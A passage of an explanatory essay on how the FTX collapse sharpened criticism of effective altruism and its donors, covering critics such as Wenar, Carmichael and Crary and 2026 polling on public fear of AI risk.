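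Forum readers wanted to know what checks MacAskill had made before joining the fund. Some defended him, arguing that professional investors had far more reason to look for the fraud and had missed it too. Others answered that MacAskill and his colleagues knew Bankman-Fried personally, which most investors did not. About a year and a half later, MacAskill explained that his lawyers had strongly opposed his speaking publicly.

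After the bankruptcy, the press paid much more attention to the movement's donors. The philosophers Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warned that the movement could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* accused effective altruists of avoiding any target likely to offend billionaires. Kate Aronoff, also in The New Republic, thought the rethinking of effective altruism might be the one good result of the crash. The criticism continued in Wired, where the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) described philosophers who captured billionaires and were then captured by them, and complained that Bankman-Fried was facing accountability while effective altruism's founders were not.

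This was a change of emphasis, since Ackermann, Torres, and Kaspersen and Wallach had all written about the money before the crash. Carmichael says that the scandal "intensified and refocused" existing criticisms, which he sorts into seven. None of the seven depends on FTX. The two philosophical criticisms are that effective altruism relies on a narrow utilitarianism that may encourage harmful means, and that it shuts out emotion and loyalty. The two about method are that it mistakes mathematical precision for truth and that it breeds arrogance. The other three, about its effects, are that it overlooks the systems that cause poverty, helps to preserve them, and becomes a pastime for the privileged people who benefit from them.

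The scandal bears most directly on the first. Bankman-Fried said he was making money in order to give it away, and someone who expects to do enormous good with a fortune may find it easier to excuse how he gets it. But MacAskill had rejected that reasoning in print before the collapse, and one man's crimes can't show that a theory caused them. The bankruptcy is even less relevant to Emba's objection, because whether a donor should put extinction risks ahead of poverty doesn't depend on whether another donor stole.

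Crary thought the attention to donors was justified but "desperately incomplete". In her view, longtermists' methods prevent them from seeing injustice. Longtermists compare amounts of wellbeing from no particular standpoint, so they miss the history that explains why some people are so vulnerable. She also asked why AI should rank above climate change. Ord accepts that environmental damage could cause political instability, making other disasters more likely. Crary suspected that longtermists preferred AI because it looked like a problem they could tackle with tools they already had. She was right to ask about indirect effects. If warming makes a catastrophic war more likely, some of the risk from war should count toward the risk from climate change, though nobody knows how much.

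No commentary by Emba on effective altruism after the collapse has come to light.

### Public concern about AI in 2026

Criticism of the movement's money continues, as in Jacobin's 2026 article on its spending, but fear of AI has spread far beyond effective altruism. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found this to be true in every one. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

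Four years earlier, Ackermann could treat such dangers as science fiction, and Flynn's interest in preventing disasters seemed foreign to many Oregon voters. The poll doesn't show that Americans have become longtermists, since many may fear for themselves and their children. "Somewhat concerned" is also a low bar, and many people who meet it might still rather pay for malaria nets.
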